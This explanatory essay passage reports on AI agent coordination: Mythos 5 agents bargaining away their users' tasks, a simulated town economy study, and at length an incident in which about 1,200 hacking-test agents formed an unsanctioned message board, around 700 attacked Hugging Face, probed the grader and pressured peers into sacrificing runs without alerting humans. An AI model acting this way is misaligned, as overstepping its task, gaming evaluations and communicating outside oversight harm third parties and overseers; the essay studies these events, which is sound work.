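In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the others handed over the program. Like the loser of the die roll, the two losers could have gone on fighting, but they kept the deal even though it meant neither was still following its own user's instructions. They had little at stake, though, and a user might reasonably object to an agent that bargains away its task without asking.

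### A town where money stops moving

Prices and wages often coordinate people who have no common plan. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested whether prices and wages also coordinate AI agents. They put 100 agents in a simulated town based on part of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked, shopped and in some cases owned businesses, and the software tracked every rupee. Most of the 91 runs lasted two simulated weeks.

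The researchers, who work for a company called Karela Technologies, then compared runs with few tourists and runs with twelve times as many.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, in rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue of each such business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages, in rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
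| Menu prices changed | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

More businesses made sales and each earned more, but almost none of the extra money reached the workers. Wages fell from 90 per cent of revenue to 20 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had about 97 per cent of the money almost two weeks later. People typically spend between a fifth and a half of such a windfall.

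The agents don't seem to have been caught in a dilemma. Owners rarely tried to change anything, and agents used the tool for setting prices only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether a reminder would have been enough, and acknowledge that the town's design made prices sticky. The agents also ran on two fairly small models. Replacing one with the other changed every outcome the researchers measured, so a town run by stronger models might behave quite differently.

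The agents seem to have failed at talking too, since 94 to 97 per cent of their invitations to a conversation did not lead to one. This was mainly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could have at once. But the agents kept sending invitations even after receiving a clear error message thousands of times.

Short runs can also understate how much agents' relative wealth changes. After two weeks, only 21 per cent of agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking. In four runs that lasted 12 weeks, 45 per cent had moved.

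### How 1,200 agents came to work together

In July 2026 a much larger group formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack, under weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. Each agent had to work alone to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back hidden data as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into this way, which they hadn't intended.

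The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found that agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, had discovered how to leave messages for each other. On the evening of 8 July, one of them asked for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

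About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform that had nothing to do with their tasks. One agent found working login details on 10 July, and the attack grew rapidly the next day after another agent confirmed a way in. Of the 533 agents that were active then and had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent joined. Most of the group stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

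The agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would grade them. They wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether it was correct. Any one of them could have made this mistake alone, but hundreds coordinated their work around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that this work did not improve the agents' scores.

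### Why didn't they leave the work to others?

The agents were producing knowledge, which sharing doesn't use up. METR noticed no free riding, though Olson's theory would lead us to expect that in a group of 1,200, most would wait for the others to make the discoveries. Agents shared what they found, often with no clear benefit to their own task, and rarely made explicit trades of favours.

Several of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them or make its task impossible. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little computing budget left and urged them to volunteer. One recruit got permission to go ahead only after accepting "permadeath". Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems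 to have given in, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

Such a sacrifice requires only a little concern for others if an agent thinks it has almost no chance of passing. Suppose it puts its chance at 2 per cent, and the experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, volunteering would give the others three more passes and lose the volunteer 0.02 of a pass. The agent should volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than 1/150 of its own. If its chance of passing were 50 per cent, it would have to value another's success at more than a sixth of its own. An entirely selfish agent would refuse in both cases.

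Recruiters therefore had good reason to look for agents that believed they had already failed. But they also persuaded an agent that still had a very large budget. It worried about giving up its chance, then decided that the chance was probably close to zero anyway and that sacrificing itself was rational.

Some agents did not put the group first. The agent that had proposed one of these types of experiment prepared to run it on itself, but decided shortly before finishing its task that the risk was too great for what the others would learn. Another refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. METR describes only this case of complete refusal, while OpenAI writes that "some agents" walked away and quotes two.

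### Rules without anyone in charge

One agent did much of the organising. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget, and it took over that agent's notes. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that started with this organiser.

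The group also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. Only the owner was allowed to replace the file, and a teammate hesitated to break that rule. It looked at how agents had handled an earlier case, then announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it put a copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

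At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too short for anyone to respond. Agents overwrote each other's work despite requests to wait. According to OpenAI, one agent kept blocking a queue that others needed, even after they asked it to pause.

Conventions spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received anything in it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others eventually copied it. Near the end, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. The group then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys so that readers could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

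These rules sometimes protected outsiders too. One agent asked for the group's consent to email a dataset's owner and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first one obeyed. But agents treated the board as the authority and didn't involve people. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

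### What caused it?

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication arose because it trains some agents to delegate work to others and communicate with them, and the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, such communication became more common as training went on. This fits the suspicion at Redwood Research that OpenAI rewards agents for their team's results. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

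Agents also influenced one another. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. It resumed after a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation.

Finally, the agents had a common aim. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and note every reason each gave.

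| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting access or tools that the group could use | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The common aim explains well why agents exchanged discoveries, since each expected to need what the others found. But it doesn't explain why an agent would end its own run for the others. Training to work in teams seems to explain that better. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run agents with and without such training in the same setting, and vary whether the agents could benefit from each other.

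In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. We therefore can't use the incident to estimate how often agents in ordinary products would do the same.

### How far can we trust the investigation?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could read only a small part themselves and left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, so their analysis may exaggerate how well the group coordinated. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model misled them. They also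 had no time to check the reasons in the table closely.

The basic counts are more reliable, because the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimate that they captured slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. But the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The high rate of participation in the attack therefore describes agents already in the group and doesn't show how likely an average agent was to join one.

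A similar incident took place on a German-language wiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers to timed research questions. The website collusion.wiki documents about 18,000 of their posts. According to the site, this was probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, but that judgment is based on the posts alone, without access to the agents' reasoning.

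### Would rival systems cooperate like this?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had unusually good conditions for cooperation, because one agent's success didn't hurt another's chances. If OpenAI had passed only the hundred best agents, every discovery an agent shared would have helped a competitor, and agents would have had a much stronger reason to keep discoveries to themselves.

About 95 per cent of the agents also ran on a single model. METR noticed that agents often seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense, and suggests this was because they were the same or similar systems working on similar tasks. Agents from different developers would have less of this shared background. The game with the cat and the dog showed that even a simple signal can fail when two models interpret it differently. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents did join in, but they came from the same company.

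The incident is good evidence that large numbers alone don't prevent coordination. No outside authority enforced the group's rules, yet more than a thousand agents did things that the investigators think no single agent could have done. But it is much weaker evidence about agents that stand to lose from each other's success.

Anthropic's experiments come closer to that case. The sellers had competing interests but cooperated easily, because higher prices benefited all of them. The three agents with conflicting orders could not all succeed, and with the older models they mostly fought or never settled. This difference suggests that how much agents gain from a deal matters more than whether their aims are identical. The truces with Mythos 5 suggest that the model matters too. But the agents in conflict were copies of each other, which may have made it easier for them to guess why the others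 were in their way.

A rival could also have exploited how openly the Hugging Face group worked. For most of the week, anyone on the board could post under any name, agents took assignments from strangers, and a single go-ahead could overcome an agent's doubts. This openness let the group grow from one request for help to hundreds of agents in a few days. A rival's agents could have joined and sent the others after false leads or persuaded them to sacrifice their runs for nothing.
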